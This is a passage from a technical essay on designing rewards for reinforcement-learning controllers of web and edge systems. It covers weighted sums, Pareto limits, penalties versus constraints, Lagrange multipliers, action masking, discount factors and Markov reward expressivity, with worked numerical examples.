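- revenue: (½ × 1 × 2)^⅓ = 1.00
- cost: (⅛ × ½ × 1)^⅓ = 0.40

Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. AHP also calculates how inconsistent the answers are, so the developers know when to ask again.

The question "How much more important is latency than cost?" has no definite answer until someone states the range for each. Developers can instead ask about specific changes, such as "How much more would you value cutting latency from 1 second to 0.1 seconds than cutting the number of servers from ten to five?" The answers then apply to components normalised over those same ranges.

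Another objection, from Samin (2022) in *Improving Priority-Awareness of Non-Functional Requirements During Decision-Making in Self-Adaptive Systems*, is that AHP and similar methods fix priorities at design time, and those priorities may no longer be right when the system meets unforeseen conditions. Samin's system adjusts them while it runs.

Even so, it starts from numbers that experts supply, which can be hard to get right. One of Samin's test cases is a network that keeps copies of data on 25 machines and has goals for cost, reliability and performance. Experts scored each goal in every state under each of two network layouts, giving 48 numbers. When the network meets all three goals, the better layout scores 41, 43 and 41. When it violates only the cost goal, one layout scores 44, 43 and 43.5. The experts presumably wanted to reward the action that corrects the problem. But all three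 scores are at least as high as when every goal is met, so no set of weights can make the immediate reward higher in the fully satisfactory state.

#### Checking how much the weights matter

After choosing weights, developers can run a *sensitivity analysis*, in which they change the weights and see what else changes. Shaikh and colleagues raised and lowered each of their four weights by 50% and recalculated the average reward of every controller in their comparison. The ranking of the controllers stayed the same each time, and also in all 81 combinations when they varied the four weights together. Their learner's smallest lead over the next-best controller was 0.067.

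They also report how far their own learner's average reward moved as each weight went from its lowest to its highest value:

| Component | Weight | Movement in average reward | Movement ÷ weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 0.55 | 0.449 | 0.82 |
| Processor efficiency | 0.25 | 0.230 | 0.92 |
| Reliability | 0.12 | 0.120 | 1.00 |
| Stability | 0.08 | 0.055 | 0.69 |

Raising a weight from half its value to one and a half times its value changes the average reward by the original weight multiplied by the component's average score. The last column is therefore the average score (negative for stability, which is a penalty), and these movements don't measure influence. The reliability score averaged 1.00, its maximum, so it added 0.12 to the reward in practically every interval, but a bonus that the learner receives whatever it does can't affect its choices, however large the bonus is.

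A choice depends on the *difference* in scores between the available actions. In an example from Feit and colleagues, their SWIM learner did nothing when it could have added a server. Satisfaction had by far the most influence on the values of the actions, but it wasn't enough by itself to put doing nothing ahead. Cost, the component with the smallest weight, made the difference.

A more serious limitation is that Shaikh and colleagues recalculated the rewards of recorded runs, so every controller behaved exactly as before. Their analysis is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the precise weights used for judging, but it doesn't show whether a learner *trained* with other weights would have behaved differently. Testing that would require retraining the learner with each combination of weights. One pass through their training data takes 2,500 one-minute intervals, or about 42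 hours, so 81 combinations would occupy a cluster for about 141 days. This kind of test is much more practical with a fast simulator such as SWIM. On real machines, retraining with each weight halved and doubled would still reveal a lot.

### Policies that no weights can select

Some good policies are out of reach however carefully developers tune the weights. Suppose a website has three possible policies, scored from 0 to 1 on rich content and on speed:

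- A scores (1, 0), with full content and slow pages.
- B scores (0, 1), with fast pages and no optional content.
- C scores (0.45, 0.45), a compromise.

All three are on the *Pareto front*, the set of policies for which no goal can improve without another getting worse. Many owners would choose C. But if content has a weight of *w* and speed has a weight of 1 − *w*, then A scores *w*, B scores 1 − *w*, and C scores 0.45 whatever *w* is. Since the two weights add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so A or B always beats C.

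If C had scored (0.55, 0.55), any *w* between 0.45 and 0.55 would have selected it. On a graph of the two scores, a weighted sum can select C only if C lies above the straight line from A to B. More generally, it can find policies where the front bulges outwards but misses those where it dents inwards. When C lies below the line, a developer would see the site switch suddenly from rich and slow with *w* at 0.51 to fast and bare with *w* at 0.49, and fine-tuning *w* would produce nothing in between.

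Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning), tested how much this matters for learners. In their first environment, Deep-Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures are farther away and each step costs a point, so there are ten best trade-offs between value and time. They used a version in which the front formed by these trade-offs dents inwards. They trained a learner for 400,000 steps with each of 11 pairs of weights and averaged the results over ten trials.

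In Deep-Sea Treasure, the weighted sum found two of the ten trade-offs, the nearest treasure and the farthest. *Chebyshev scalarisation* measures how far each goal falls short of an ideal value, multiplies the shortfalls by weights, and picks the action whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the website example, with an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A and B but 0.275 for C, so it picks C. In Deep-Sea Treasure, this method found three of the ten trade-offs. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once without weights, found nine.

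The second environment, Four-Room, has three goals, one for each type of object the learner can collect. The weighted sum did better here, finding 12 different trade-offs from 64 sets of weights to Chebyshev's 9, according to the results table (the text gives 14 and 11). There were too many states for Pareto Q-learning.

The first result is mathematically expected, since a weighted sum can reach only the two ends of a front that curves inwards along its whole length. It confirms this limit but does not show how often real systems have such fronts. The poor performance of Chebyshev scalarisation seems more informative. In principle, the method can select a compromise like C, but Shah and Jeewa note that it is not guaranteed to reach the Pareto front when a learner applies it one action at a time. Replacing the weighted sum with a more sophisticated formula may therefore not be enough.

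This limitation is often harmless in practice, because a system can mix policies. If the website used A half the time and B half the time, it would average (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both goals. SWIM's dimmer does something similar within each minute, since a setting of 0.5 adds optional content to half the requests. The limitation matters more when mixing causes problems. Users may dislike a site that is slow every other hour, and each switch may require booting servers. If developers try a range of weights and get only extreme policies, they could add intermediate actions, turn one goal into a limit (the subject of the next section), or use a utility function that isn't a weighted sum.

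### Averaging before or after a non-linear utility

A utility function is *non-linear* if an extra unit of quality isn't always worth the same, as with any score that has a limit or a bend. With such a function, developers have to decide whether to average the results and then score the average, or score each result and then average the scores, because the two methods can favour different policies.

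Suppose a hosting contract earns 1 point if availability is at least 99% and nothing otherwise. Over ten months, two policies give:

| Policy | Availability | Score of the average | Average of the monthly scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 99.2% in nine months, 95% in one | 98.78% → 0 | 0.9 |
| Uneven | 100% in six months, 97.8% in four | 99.12% → 1 | 0.6 |

The uneven policy is better if the contract applies to the ten-month average, but the steady policy is better if it applies to each month. The developers have to find out which calculation the contract requires.

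*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard names *scalarised expected returns* (SER) for scoring the average and *expected scalarised returns* (ESR) for averaging the scores. The two are always equal with a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Developers who use only weighted sums therefore never have to think about the difference.

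The choice also determines whether mixing policies helps. Suppose the website's utility is the *lower* of its two scores, so a high score on one goal can't make up for a low score on the other. Alternating between A and B gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), so its utility under SER is 0.5, which beats C's 0.45. Under ESR, alternating gets zero because one of the two scores is zero every time, so C is best.

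GX-Chen and colleagues, who study single decisions rather than long sequences, point out that ESR always has a best policy without randomness, while SER may need a random one. SER is also harder to learn, because the learner receives individual results and not the long-run average. For example, one month at 97.8% scores zero under the contract, even if the policy's average is well above 99%. A learner that averages these scores is optimising ESR, whatever its developers intended.

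The same choice arises inside a single interval. SWIM's satisfaction formula scores the *average* latency. If half the requests take 0.02 seconds and half take 1.98, the average is 1 second and the score is −0.50. Scoring each request first and then averaging would give −0.02, because the score falls slowly above 1 second.

Moreno and his co-authors have used two different utility functions for an auction website. The one in *Comparing Model-Based Predictive Approaches to Self-Adaptation* tests whether the average response time is within a limit, while the one in *Proactive Self-Adaptation under Uncertainty* tests each response separately. Suppose the limit is 0.75 seconds, and 90 of 100 responses take 0.1 seconds while the other 10 take 5 seconds. The average is 0.59 seconds, so the first function credits revenue for all 100 responses and the second for 90. If the slow responses took 10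 seconds instead, the average would be 1.09 seconds. The first function would then credit no revenue and apply a penalty, while the second would still credit revenue for 90 responses.

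## Goals that must not be traded away

A weighted sum lets a gain on one goal make up for a loss on any other. This works for a goal like low cost, where any improvement helps, but less well for a *limit*, which is a level the system should keep whatever else happens. *Genetic Programming for Self-Adaptive Auto-Scaling of Microservices* (2026) gives two typical limits: the system should answer 90% of requests within 500 milliseconds, and more than 95% of requests should succeed. Doing much better than this earns no credit in that paper, because it suggests that the system is running too many servers.

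### Is a service-level objective a limit or a price?

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, argue that making a service-level objective (SLO) one term of a weighted reward is a category error. An SLO is a condition the system must meet, whereas a weight sets how much of one thing to give up for another. Putting the SLO into the sum therefore changes its meaning, and more accurate measurements don't fix this. Khilji et al. want developers to derive objectives from operational contracts and treat them as hard constraints or preferred distributions of outcomes.

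The edge autoscaler from the earlier sections can trade away its most important goal. Shaikh and colleagues describe latency guarantees as its primary objective, but slightly exceeding the 50-millisecond limit lowers the reward by only 0.275 points after weighting. Processor efficiency can add as much as 0.25, and not starting three replicas avoids a penalty of 0.12. Together these can outweigh the latency penalty by reaching 0.37, so missing the target can earn more immediate reward than meeting it.

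Khilji and colleagues also examine an autoscaler that Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini published in 2019. Its cost formula weights keeping the service agreement at 0.90, resources at 0.09 and reconfigurations at 0.01. The learner reconfigured the system about 1,500 times per test window, against 56 times for a simple threshold rule, but this difference barely affected the total cost. This is good evidence that a single number can hide behaviour an operator would care about. It is weaker evidence for the category error, because the hidden quantity was reconfigurations rather than the SLO, and changing their weight never changed which controller won.

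Many service-level objectives (SLOs) can be traded off, and operators do this every day. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru, 2026) models a platform where devices send small computing tasks and a controller places each one on a nearby edge server or in the distant cloud. Critical tasks have to finish within 50 milliseconds and analytics tasks within 90. The operator assigns a penalty of 10 points to a missed critical task and 2 points to a missed analytics task. Demand equals the capacity of the edge servers, so some tasks have to miss their deadlines. Even the best possible policy, computed exactly, misses 2.1% of critical tasks and 15.8% of analytics tasks.

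A designer can test the two positions by asking the owner about a specific case. For example, a contract might refund $1,000 for any month in which a site misses its target, while meeting the target in December would take $5,000 of extra servers. If the owner would happily pay the refund, the SLO is a price, and a reward that subtracts $1,000 for a missed month represents it correctly. If the owner would be alarmed to learn that the software had missed the target on purpose, perhaps because customers might leave, the refund is only part of the cost. If nobody knows the rest of the cost, a limit is easier to state than a price.

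Cases like overload are harder for the argument that trading off a service-level objective (SLO) is a category error. When no available action can meet the SLO, the system still needs some way to choose between bad outcomes, so "category error" seems too strong as a general verdict. But a weight that developers found by trial and error isn't a price anyone agreed to in a contract, so it makes sense to treat an SLO as a limit until its owner sets a price for missing it.

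### How large a penalty has to be

The simplest way to protect a limit is to subtract a large penalty whenever the system breaks it. In an invented example, each server costs 1 point per interval, and the owner accepts late pages in at most 2% of intervals. The table gives the average cost per interval, including the penalty, for four numbers of servers:

| Servers | Late intervals | Penalty 10 | Penalty 50 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
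|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | **6.0** | 10.0 | 15.0 | 105.0 |
| 6 | 4% | 6.4 | **8.0** | 10.0 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 1% | 8.1 | 8.5 | **9.0** | 18.0 |
| 12 | 0.1% | 12.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 | **13.0** |

The cheapest option in each column is in bold. With a penalty of 10 or 50, the learner breaks the limit because the penalty for late pages is less than the cost of renting more servers. With a penalty of 1,000, it runs 12 servers when 8 would be enough. Only penalties between about 67 and 444 lead to the right choice, and this range depends on prices. If servers cost three times as much, a penalty of 100 would make 6 servers the cheapest option, and the site would break its limit again.

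A very large penalty also makes the other goals hard to learn. With 8 servers and a penalty of 1,000, the reward is usually −8, but in one interval out of a hundred it is −1,008. The learner would need about 9,900 one-minute intervals, or nearly a week, to estimate the average reward with a standard error of 1 point, the amount deducted for each server.

In *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (Filippini, 2026), a second learner searched for the penalty. The first learner chose between zero and ten replicas of a program on a simulated edge server. Its reward weighted the probability of rejecting requests by *w* and the cost of replicas by 1 − *w*. If the cost of all ten replicas is scaled to 1, an extra replica is worthwhile at *w* = 0.99 if it cuts rejections by 0.1 percentage points, but at *w* = 0.1 it would have to cut them by 90 percentage points. The second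 learner settled on weights between 0.8 and 0.9, and in a representative run at 0.85 the rejection probability stayed below the 5% limit. But the first learner trained for 15,000 steps with each weight, which would take more than ten days at one decision a minute.

A bonus for success also increases the effective penalty for failure. If a learner earns 1 point for finishing a task on time and loses 10 for a miss, a miss leaves it 11 points worse off than a success. Golla and colleagues show that adding this bonus to penalties of 10 and 2 changes the operator's ratio of 5 to 1 into 11 to 3, or about 3.7 to 1. In one of their larger systems, this shift left even a perfect learner's cost 10.4% above the lowest possible. Penalties of 10.67 and 1.33 would restore the ratio in the two-class system. Using a single penalty for all tasks raised costs far more, to between 65% and 118% above the optimum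 across four systems.

A fixed penalty gives the learner an incentive to break the limit less often, but does not by itself guarantee that the learner will stay within it.

### A strict order of priorities

A *lexicographic* order ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. The outcome that does better on the most important goal ranks higher, and the next goal matters only when there is a tie. The auction site's goals were ordered this way.

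Exact ties are rare with measurements such as latency, so developers usually need a threshold below which all values count as equally good. Without one, the learner in the example would always rent 12 servers, because 0.1% late is better than 1%. With a threshold of 2%, a learner could proceed as follows:

1. Estimate the rate of late pages and the cost separately for each action.
2. Discard the actions with a rate above 2%.
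3. Choose the cheapest of the rest.
4. If none are left, choose the action with the lowest rate.

Under this rule, the learner chooses 8 servers in normal traffic. When an overload makes every option late, it chooses the one that is late least often, so no special exception is needed to stop it from removing servers. No saving can outweigh a broken limit if the estimates are right, but a slight error can make a true rate of 2.2% pass as 1.9%.

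Combining strictly ranked goals into one number risks breaking their order. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to write research proposals, has five primary criteria and four secondary ones. Its published formula counts only the primary criteria once a proposal meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts all nine. A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria therefore scores 7, higher than the 5 given to a proposal that meets all five primary criteria.

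Giving each primary criterion 5 points and each secondary criterion 1 point would fix this for a single decision, since all four secondary criteria together are worth less than one primary criterion. It would fail again once a learner adds up rewards over time, because meeting all four secondary criteria in two intervals earns 8 points, more than the 5 for meeting one primary criterion in one interval.

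### A limit with an adjustable penalty

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps limits separate from the reward. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a learning problem by its states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and reward. The constrained version adds one or more measurements, each with a limit on its expected total or average. The learner looks for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the limits, so the owner can specify "at most 2% late" without choosing a penalty for lateness.

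A common way to solve such a problem is to let the software adjust the penalty. This adjustable penalty is the *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. The learner first improves its policy with the current λ, and the software then updates λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured rate − limit))

The step size η controls how quickly λ changes. *HybridFlow* (2025), which divides language-model work between local devices and the cloud, applies the same kind of update to a budget and describes λ as a shadow price that rises with overuse.

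Here is the procedure for the site in the earlier table, with λ as the penalty, a starting value of 50, and a step size that changes λ by 10 for each percentage point above or below the limit:

| Round | λ | Cheapest choice | Late intervals | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6 servers | 4% | +20 |
| 2 | 70 | 8 servers | 1% | −10 |
| 3 | 60 | 6 servers | 4% | +20 |
| 4 | 80 | 8 servers | 1% | −10 |
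| 5 | 70 | 8 servers | 1% | −10 |
| 6 | 60 | 6 servers | 4% | +20 |

The multiplier rises while the site breaks the limit and falls when the late rate is below it. From round 3 onwards, the late rate repeats a cycle of 4%, 1% and 1%. The average is exactly 2%, so the site meets its limit on average but breaks it in one round out of three.

*A Constrained RL Approach for Cost-Efficient Delivery of Latency-Sensitive Applications* (Aygün, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) used this method to route packets through a simulated network. The goal was to minimise the cost of network capacity while delivering at least 70% of one stream of packets and 60% of another on time. During training, the multipliers rose while deliveries were below target, then gradually fell and levelled off. The final policy met both targets at a lower cost than two standard routing algorithms, one of which missed a target in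 the heaviest traffic. But the targets were fairly loose, and the learner trained for 30,000 simulated episodes before the test.

Golla and colleagues set a harder test, because they could compare the learner with the exact optimum. They told it to miss no more than 2.1% of critical tasks, the optimum's own rate, and trained it ten times for about 100,000 steps. The cost column shows how far each controller's misses, in the operator's points, exceeded the lowest possible total:

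| Controller | Critical tasks missed | Cost above optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 2.1% | 0% |
| Learner with multiplier | 2.6% | 10% |
| Learner with fixed penalties of 10 and 2 | 2.9% | 11% |
| Learner with one penalty for all tasks | 11.3% | 117% |
| Reservation rule, tuned by exhaustive search | 1.3% | 16% |

Only one of the ten runs with the multiplier met the 2.1% target, and the multiplier's small advantage over fixed penalties wasn't statistically significant. The reservation rule, which lets an analytics task use an edge server only when a queue is empty, met the target. It scores worse than both the learner with the multiplier and the one with penalties of 10 and 2, because it misses 24.1% of analytics tasks. It would be the better controller if 2.1% were a strict limit.

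The target was clearly within reach, but the learner missed it because the multiplier moved too slowly. In the second half of training, the learner still missed 2.9% of critical tasks, 0.8 percentage points above the target. With the chosen step size, that excess raised the multiplier by only 0.008 per update, and the whole run had about 98 updates. The multiplier started at 10 and ended at 13.7. In the largest system, with four edge servers and three classes of task, no run met both targets, and the cost was 68% above the optimum.

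Limits that contradict each other cause a different problem. Golla and colleagues rebuilt a published design that raises a class's penalty whenever more than 5% of its tasks miss. In their two-class system, no policy can meet that target for both classes, so the penalties kept growing. In one version they rose from 10 and 2 to 28.8 and 15.8, which took away most of the critical tasks' priority, and the learner missed 6.3% of those tasks. Before using multipliers, developers should check that some policy can meet all the limits at once, ideally at the busiest time of day.

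### What the limit covers, and when

In theory, a multiplier λ leads to the best policy that stays within the limit, provided that such a policy exists and the learner finds the best response to each value of λ. Even then, the guarantee usually applies to an average, so a single interval can still violate the limit badly. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a multiplier to control errors in chemical simulations, describes the result as a soft constraint.

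The guarantee also applies only to the policy at the end of learning. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that a policy that is safe after training may still cause harm while it collects experience. On a live website, that harm reaches users. If 10% of the learner's actions are random and half of those make pages late, 5% of intervals are late even if its other actions cause no lateness. The site then cannot meet a 2% limit while this exploration lasts. The multiplier would keep rising, and the site would keep renting more servers to offset lateness caused by the random actions.

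### Removing actions before the learner chooses

Some limits apply to the actions themselves, and software can check these in advance. For example, a system can't remove a server if none are running. Khilji and colleagues point out that the control interface already specifies such conditions, so a learner shouldn't have to discover them from data.

*Action masking* removes forbidden actions from the options a learner can choose. A learner that uses Q-values can skip them both when it picks the action with the highest value and when it picks at random. Other learners give each action a score and convert the scores into probabilities. For these, *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes replacing a forbidden action's score with a large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. If three actions have probabilities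 of 67%, 24% and 9% and the mask removes the first, the other two rise to 73% and 27%.

For SWIM, Feit and colleagues instead punish illegal actions with a fixed penalty in every reward component. The learner has to try illegal actions to find out that they are bad, and it still picks them occasionally while exploring. If two of the five actions are illegal in some state and 10% of choices are random, the learner wastes 4% of its decisions there. The neural network may also generalise too far, so that a penalty for removing the last permitted server makes it less likely to remove the one before. The penalty also becomes part of the scores for satisfaction, revenue and cost, although it is unrelated to them. Masking illegal actions would avoid these problems and take only a few lines of code.

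*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared masking invalid actions with penalizing them in a game. Masking still worked well as the number of invalid actions grew, while penalized learners sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. SWIM has only five actions, so the difference there would probably be smaller.

A mask guarantees that the software follows a rule, even during exploration, but only if the software can check the rule before it acts. A mask also checks each action separately. In Golla and colleagues' system, a rule sends each task to the fastest edge server if the task will finish there in time, and otherwise to the cloud. No single placement on an edge server breaks a limit, yet 11.7% of critical tasks miss their deadlines because analytics tasks have already filled the queues.

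A latency limit is harder to turn into a mask, because latency depends on what happens after the action. In *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025), a learner divides the bandwidth of a simulated mobile network among video, voice and virtual-reality gaming. Before each division takes effect, a separate model predicts the latency for each service. If a predicted latency exceeds a limit, the software substitutes the most similar division that the model predicts will be safe.

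Nagib and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives in familiar conditions, with new traffic, with a stricter limit, and with both changes together. A learner with the latency goal inside a weighted reward used the least bandwidth but broke the long-term limit in all four settings. A learner with a multiplier did well at preventing individual violations only when conditions resembled its training. Nagib and colleagues' method cut individual violations by up to 93.24% and bandwidth use by up to 22.13% relative to the baselines. The weighted-reward learner used the same algorithm and reward as their method, so that comparison is good evidence that the safety check made the difference. The learner with a multiplier used a different algorithm, which may explain part of its result.

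This protection depends on how accurate the model's predictions are. The model's typical error was 4.42 milliseconds, while the gaming limit was 10 milliseconds in some tests and 5 in others. The method did worse with the 5-millisecond limit, where the error was nearly as large as the limit. Developers could subtract a safety margin from the limit, but with a 5-millisecond limit and an error this large, that would leave the learner with hardly any actions to choose from.

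## Delayed effects, goals over a period and extra guiding rewards

Most of the scores and limits described so far need only one interval's measurements. But some actions bring benefits only several intervals later, and some goals apply to a whole month. In SWIM, lowering the dimmer speeds up pages at once, while a new server has to boot before it helps. Feit and colleagues note that a learner might favour the dimmer for this reason. Whether it does depends largely on the discount factor γ.

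### Choosing between the server and the dimmer

Suppose traffic has risen and will stay high. The learner decides every 20 seconds, and a server takes 60 seconds, or three intervals, to boot. Compared with doing nothing, lowering the dimmer is worth 2 points per interval from the start. A new server loses 1 point in each of the first three intervals, because the owner is paying for a machine that serves nobody yet, and is worth 4 points per interval after that. (These numbers are invented.) If the learner sticks with its choice, the returns are:

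- dimmer: 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1 − γ)
- server: −1 − γ − γ² + 4γ³ + 4γ⁴ + … = (5γ³ − 1)/(1 − γ)

| γ | Return from the dimmer | Return from the server |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| 0.8 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 20.0 | 26.5 |
| 0.95 | 40.0 | 65.7 |

The preference changes where 5γ³ − 1 = 2, at γ ≈ 0.84. Below that, the learner gives up the revenue from optional content indefinitely to avoid one minute of slow pages.

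A high γ can be a poor choice because the surge may be short. If the surge lasts *n* intervals and the benefits end with it, the server earns 4(*n* − 3) − 3 points without discounting and the dimmer earns 2*n*, so the server is better only if the surge lasts at least eight intervals, or 160 seconds. The discount factor can represent this uncertainty about the surge's length. If a surge has a 10% chance of ending after each interval, the expected undiscounted total is the same as the discounted total with γ = 0.9. Developers who know roughly how long surges last can use this to choose an initial value for γ. A high γ also slows learning, because the return includes more future rewards and therefore more random variation.

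The discount factor applies per decision, not per second. If the developers halve the interval to 10 seconds, booting takes six intervals, and the learner chooses the server only if γ⁶ exceeds 0.6, which requires γ to be above about 0.92. A learner with γ = 0.9 would switch from the server to the dimmer just because it makes decisions more often. To discount future rewards at the same rate per second as before, the developers would have to raise γ to √0.9, or about 0.95.

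Another way to deal with delay is to wait before computing the reward. In *SAIR*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an autoscaler for chains of machine-learning services, such as one that prepares images, classifies them and formats the results. A language model picks the actions, and its prompt contains past decisions with their rewards. In each 30-second round, the software changes the resources, lets the system settle, and computes one reward. Su and colleagues treat every round as a separate problem, called a *contextual bandit*, in which future rewards don't count (equivalent to γ = 0).

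Such a design works if an action's effects appear within the round. But Su and colleagues say a new copy of a service that uses a graphics processor (GPU) typically takes 30 to 60 seconds to start, so the reward could include the copy's cost but not its benefit. Their system can also change the share of a GPU's time that a service may use, which takes effect within milliseconds. The dimmer has the same advantage over adding servers.

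### Goals that belong to a whole month

A service-level objective often covers a period, and the amount of failure it permits is called an *error budget*. If pages must be on time in 99% of the minutes in a 30-day month, the budget is 432 of the 43,200 minutes.

Suppose that the month has 600 busy minutes in which pages are late unless the site rents extra capacity for $2 a minute, and that the owner has to refund $1,000 if more than 432 minutes are late:

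| Plan | Late minutes | Extra capacity | Refund | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rent | 600 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always rent | 0 | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Rent in 168 busy minutes | 432 | $336 | $0 | $336 |

The last plan is best, but a fixed penalty per late minute can't make a learner prefer it. With a penalty below $2, the learner never rents, and with a penalty above $2, it always does. At exactly $2, all three plans score the same. The fixed penalty fails because the right action depends on how many late minutes have already occurred, and the state doesn't include that count. A busy minute on the 3rd therefore looks the same to the learner as one on the 28th with the same traffic, response time and servers.

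The developers can solve this by adding the number of late minutes so far and the time left in the month to the state, and subtracting $1,000 when the number of late minutes goes from 432 to 433. The reward still depends only on the current and next states, but now the learner can find the best plan. It can also learn to save some of the allowed late minutes when it can't predict how many busy minutes are still to come.

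The timing of the penalty matters too. If the developers subtracted the refund on the last day of the month, when the owner pays it, the refund would hardly affect the decisions of a learner with γ = 0.99. At one decision a minute, a $1,000 loss 1,000 minutes away has a discounted value of about 4 cents. Subtracting the refund at the 433rd late minute avoids most of this problem.

Such a reward also reproduces a flaw in the contract. After the 433rd late minute, the refund is due anyway, so the learner has no incentive to keep pages fast for the rest of the month. An owner who still cares about visitors during that time needs to add a penalty for each late minute.

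### Tasks that no reward of the usual kind can express

Researchers call a reward *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible histories. For each, they proved that some combinations of task and environment have no Markov reward that expresses the task.

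One example is a grid in which the learner should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. The state contains only the learner's position. No Markov reward can make the four acceptable policies better than all others.

A website version of a similar example shows why. Suppose a site has two layouts, A and B, and the owner will accept either as long as it is the same by day and by night. The choice of layout doesn't affect the traffic, so the return is a daytime part plus a night-time part. Write AB for the policy that uses A by day and B by night. Then:

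AA + BB = AB + BA

Both sides contain each layout's daytime part and night-time part once. If AA and BB both have the highest possible return, the returns of the two inconsistent policies must add up to twice that maximum. Neither can exceed the maximum, so both must equal it. Any reward that makes the two consistent policies optimal therefore makes the inconsistent ones optimal too.

As with the error budget, adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the state includes the previous period's layout, the developers can reward a match. The theorem therefore limits rewards for a *given* state, and developers can often change what the state contains. They can't add everything, because each extra variable multiplies the number of situations the learner has to explore.

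#### How to test whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that either finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies, it works like this:

1. Calculate how often each acceptable policy visits each state, giving later visits less weight.
2. Do the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
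3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return and the others to have a return at least ε lower.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, to find the rewards with the largest ε.
5. If ε is above zero, those rewards express the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward does.

For the two layouts, step 3 requires both AB and BA to be at least ε below AA. But AB and BA have the same total as AA and BB, so ε can't be above zero.

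Requiring equal returns is sometimes stricter than necessary. If the owner only wants layout A to appear at least once a day, then AA, AB and BA are acceptable and BB isn't. No reward gives the three acceptable policies equal returns and BB a lower one. But a reward of 1 for each use of A gives AA 2 points, AB and BA 1 each, and BB zero. This ranks BB last, although a learner would then always choose AA. Abel and colleagues found that more tasks can be expressed under this looser requirement. It doesn't help with the demand for consistency, because the returns of AA and BB add up to the same total as those of AB and BA, so AA and BB can't both beat AB and BA.

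To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of these sets had no suitable reward, and the share was higher when the acceptable policies were less alike. Randomly chosen tasks probably resemble real ones only loosely, so we can't tell from these results how often a site owner will run into the problem.

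The test has limited use for self-adaptive software. It needs a finite list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, and developers use online learning largely because they don't know those probabilities. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A reward that developers check in a simulator might therefore fail to express the same task on the real site. The test seems most useful on a small model of one suspect requirement, such as a budget or a demand for consistency, before weeks of training.

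### Rewards that differ from the goal on purpose

Even if a reward expresses the goal exactly, it may not be the best one to learn from. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, distinguish the designer's reward from the learner's. The designer's *objective reward*, R_O, measures what the designer wants, and it is fixed. The learner's reward, R(θ), has adjustable parameters θ. The *optimal reward problem* is to choose the parameters that lead to the most objective reward:

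θ* = arg max U(θ)

U(θ) is the long-run average of R_O when the learner pursues R(θ). To evaluate a candidate reward, the designer lets the learner pursue it and scores the resulting behaviour with R_O. R_O itself is a best choice for a learner with no limitations, but a learner that can't look far ahead or has a wrong model of the world may do better with a different reward.

Sorg and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated bird looking for worms in a grid of nine cells, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm is always at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The objective reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The worm is never more than six steps away, so a bird that plans six steps ahead gains nothing from a different reward. A bird that plans only three steps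 ahead often finds no reward within reach, so it has no reason to go anywhere.

Sorg and colleagues then let the software adjust the learner's reward during operation, using the objective reward to judge each adjustment. The adjustable terms included a bonus for places the bird hadn't visited recently. With these terms, birds that planned three to five steps ahead performed optimally, because the bonus drew them out of empty corridors. Birds that planned fewer than three steps ahead improved but stayed below the optimum. When they instead gave each combination of situation and action its own adjustable reward, birds with any planning depth approached the optimum.

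The bird's short planning depth resembles a low discount factor. In the server example, with γ = 0.8, the learner's expected return is 10 points from the dimmer and 7.8 from the server, so a one-off bonus of 2.3 points for starting a server would make it choose the server. That would benefit an owner who expects the traffic to last. But at night, when an extra server has no benefit and its rent takes away 1 point per interval, the learner could repeatedly start a server, collect the bonus and shut the server down, gaining 1.3 points each time. Raising γ would be the better solution, if the learner can handle it.

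Sorg and colleagues' result is good evidence for the principle, but their birds plan with a model in a tiny world, whereas SWIM's learner estimates Q-values from experience. The best reward also depends on the learner's weaknesses, so a bonus that used to help may do harm after developers replace the learning algorithm with a better one.

#### Deciding when to step in

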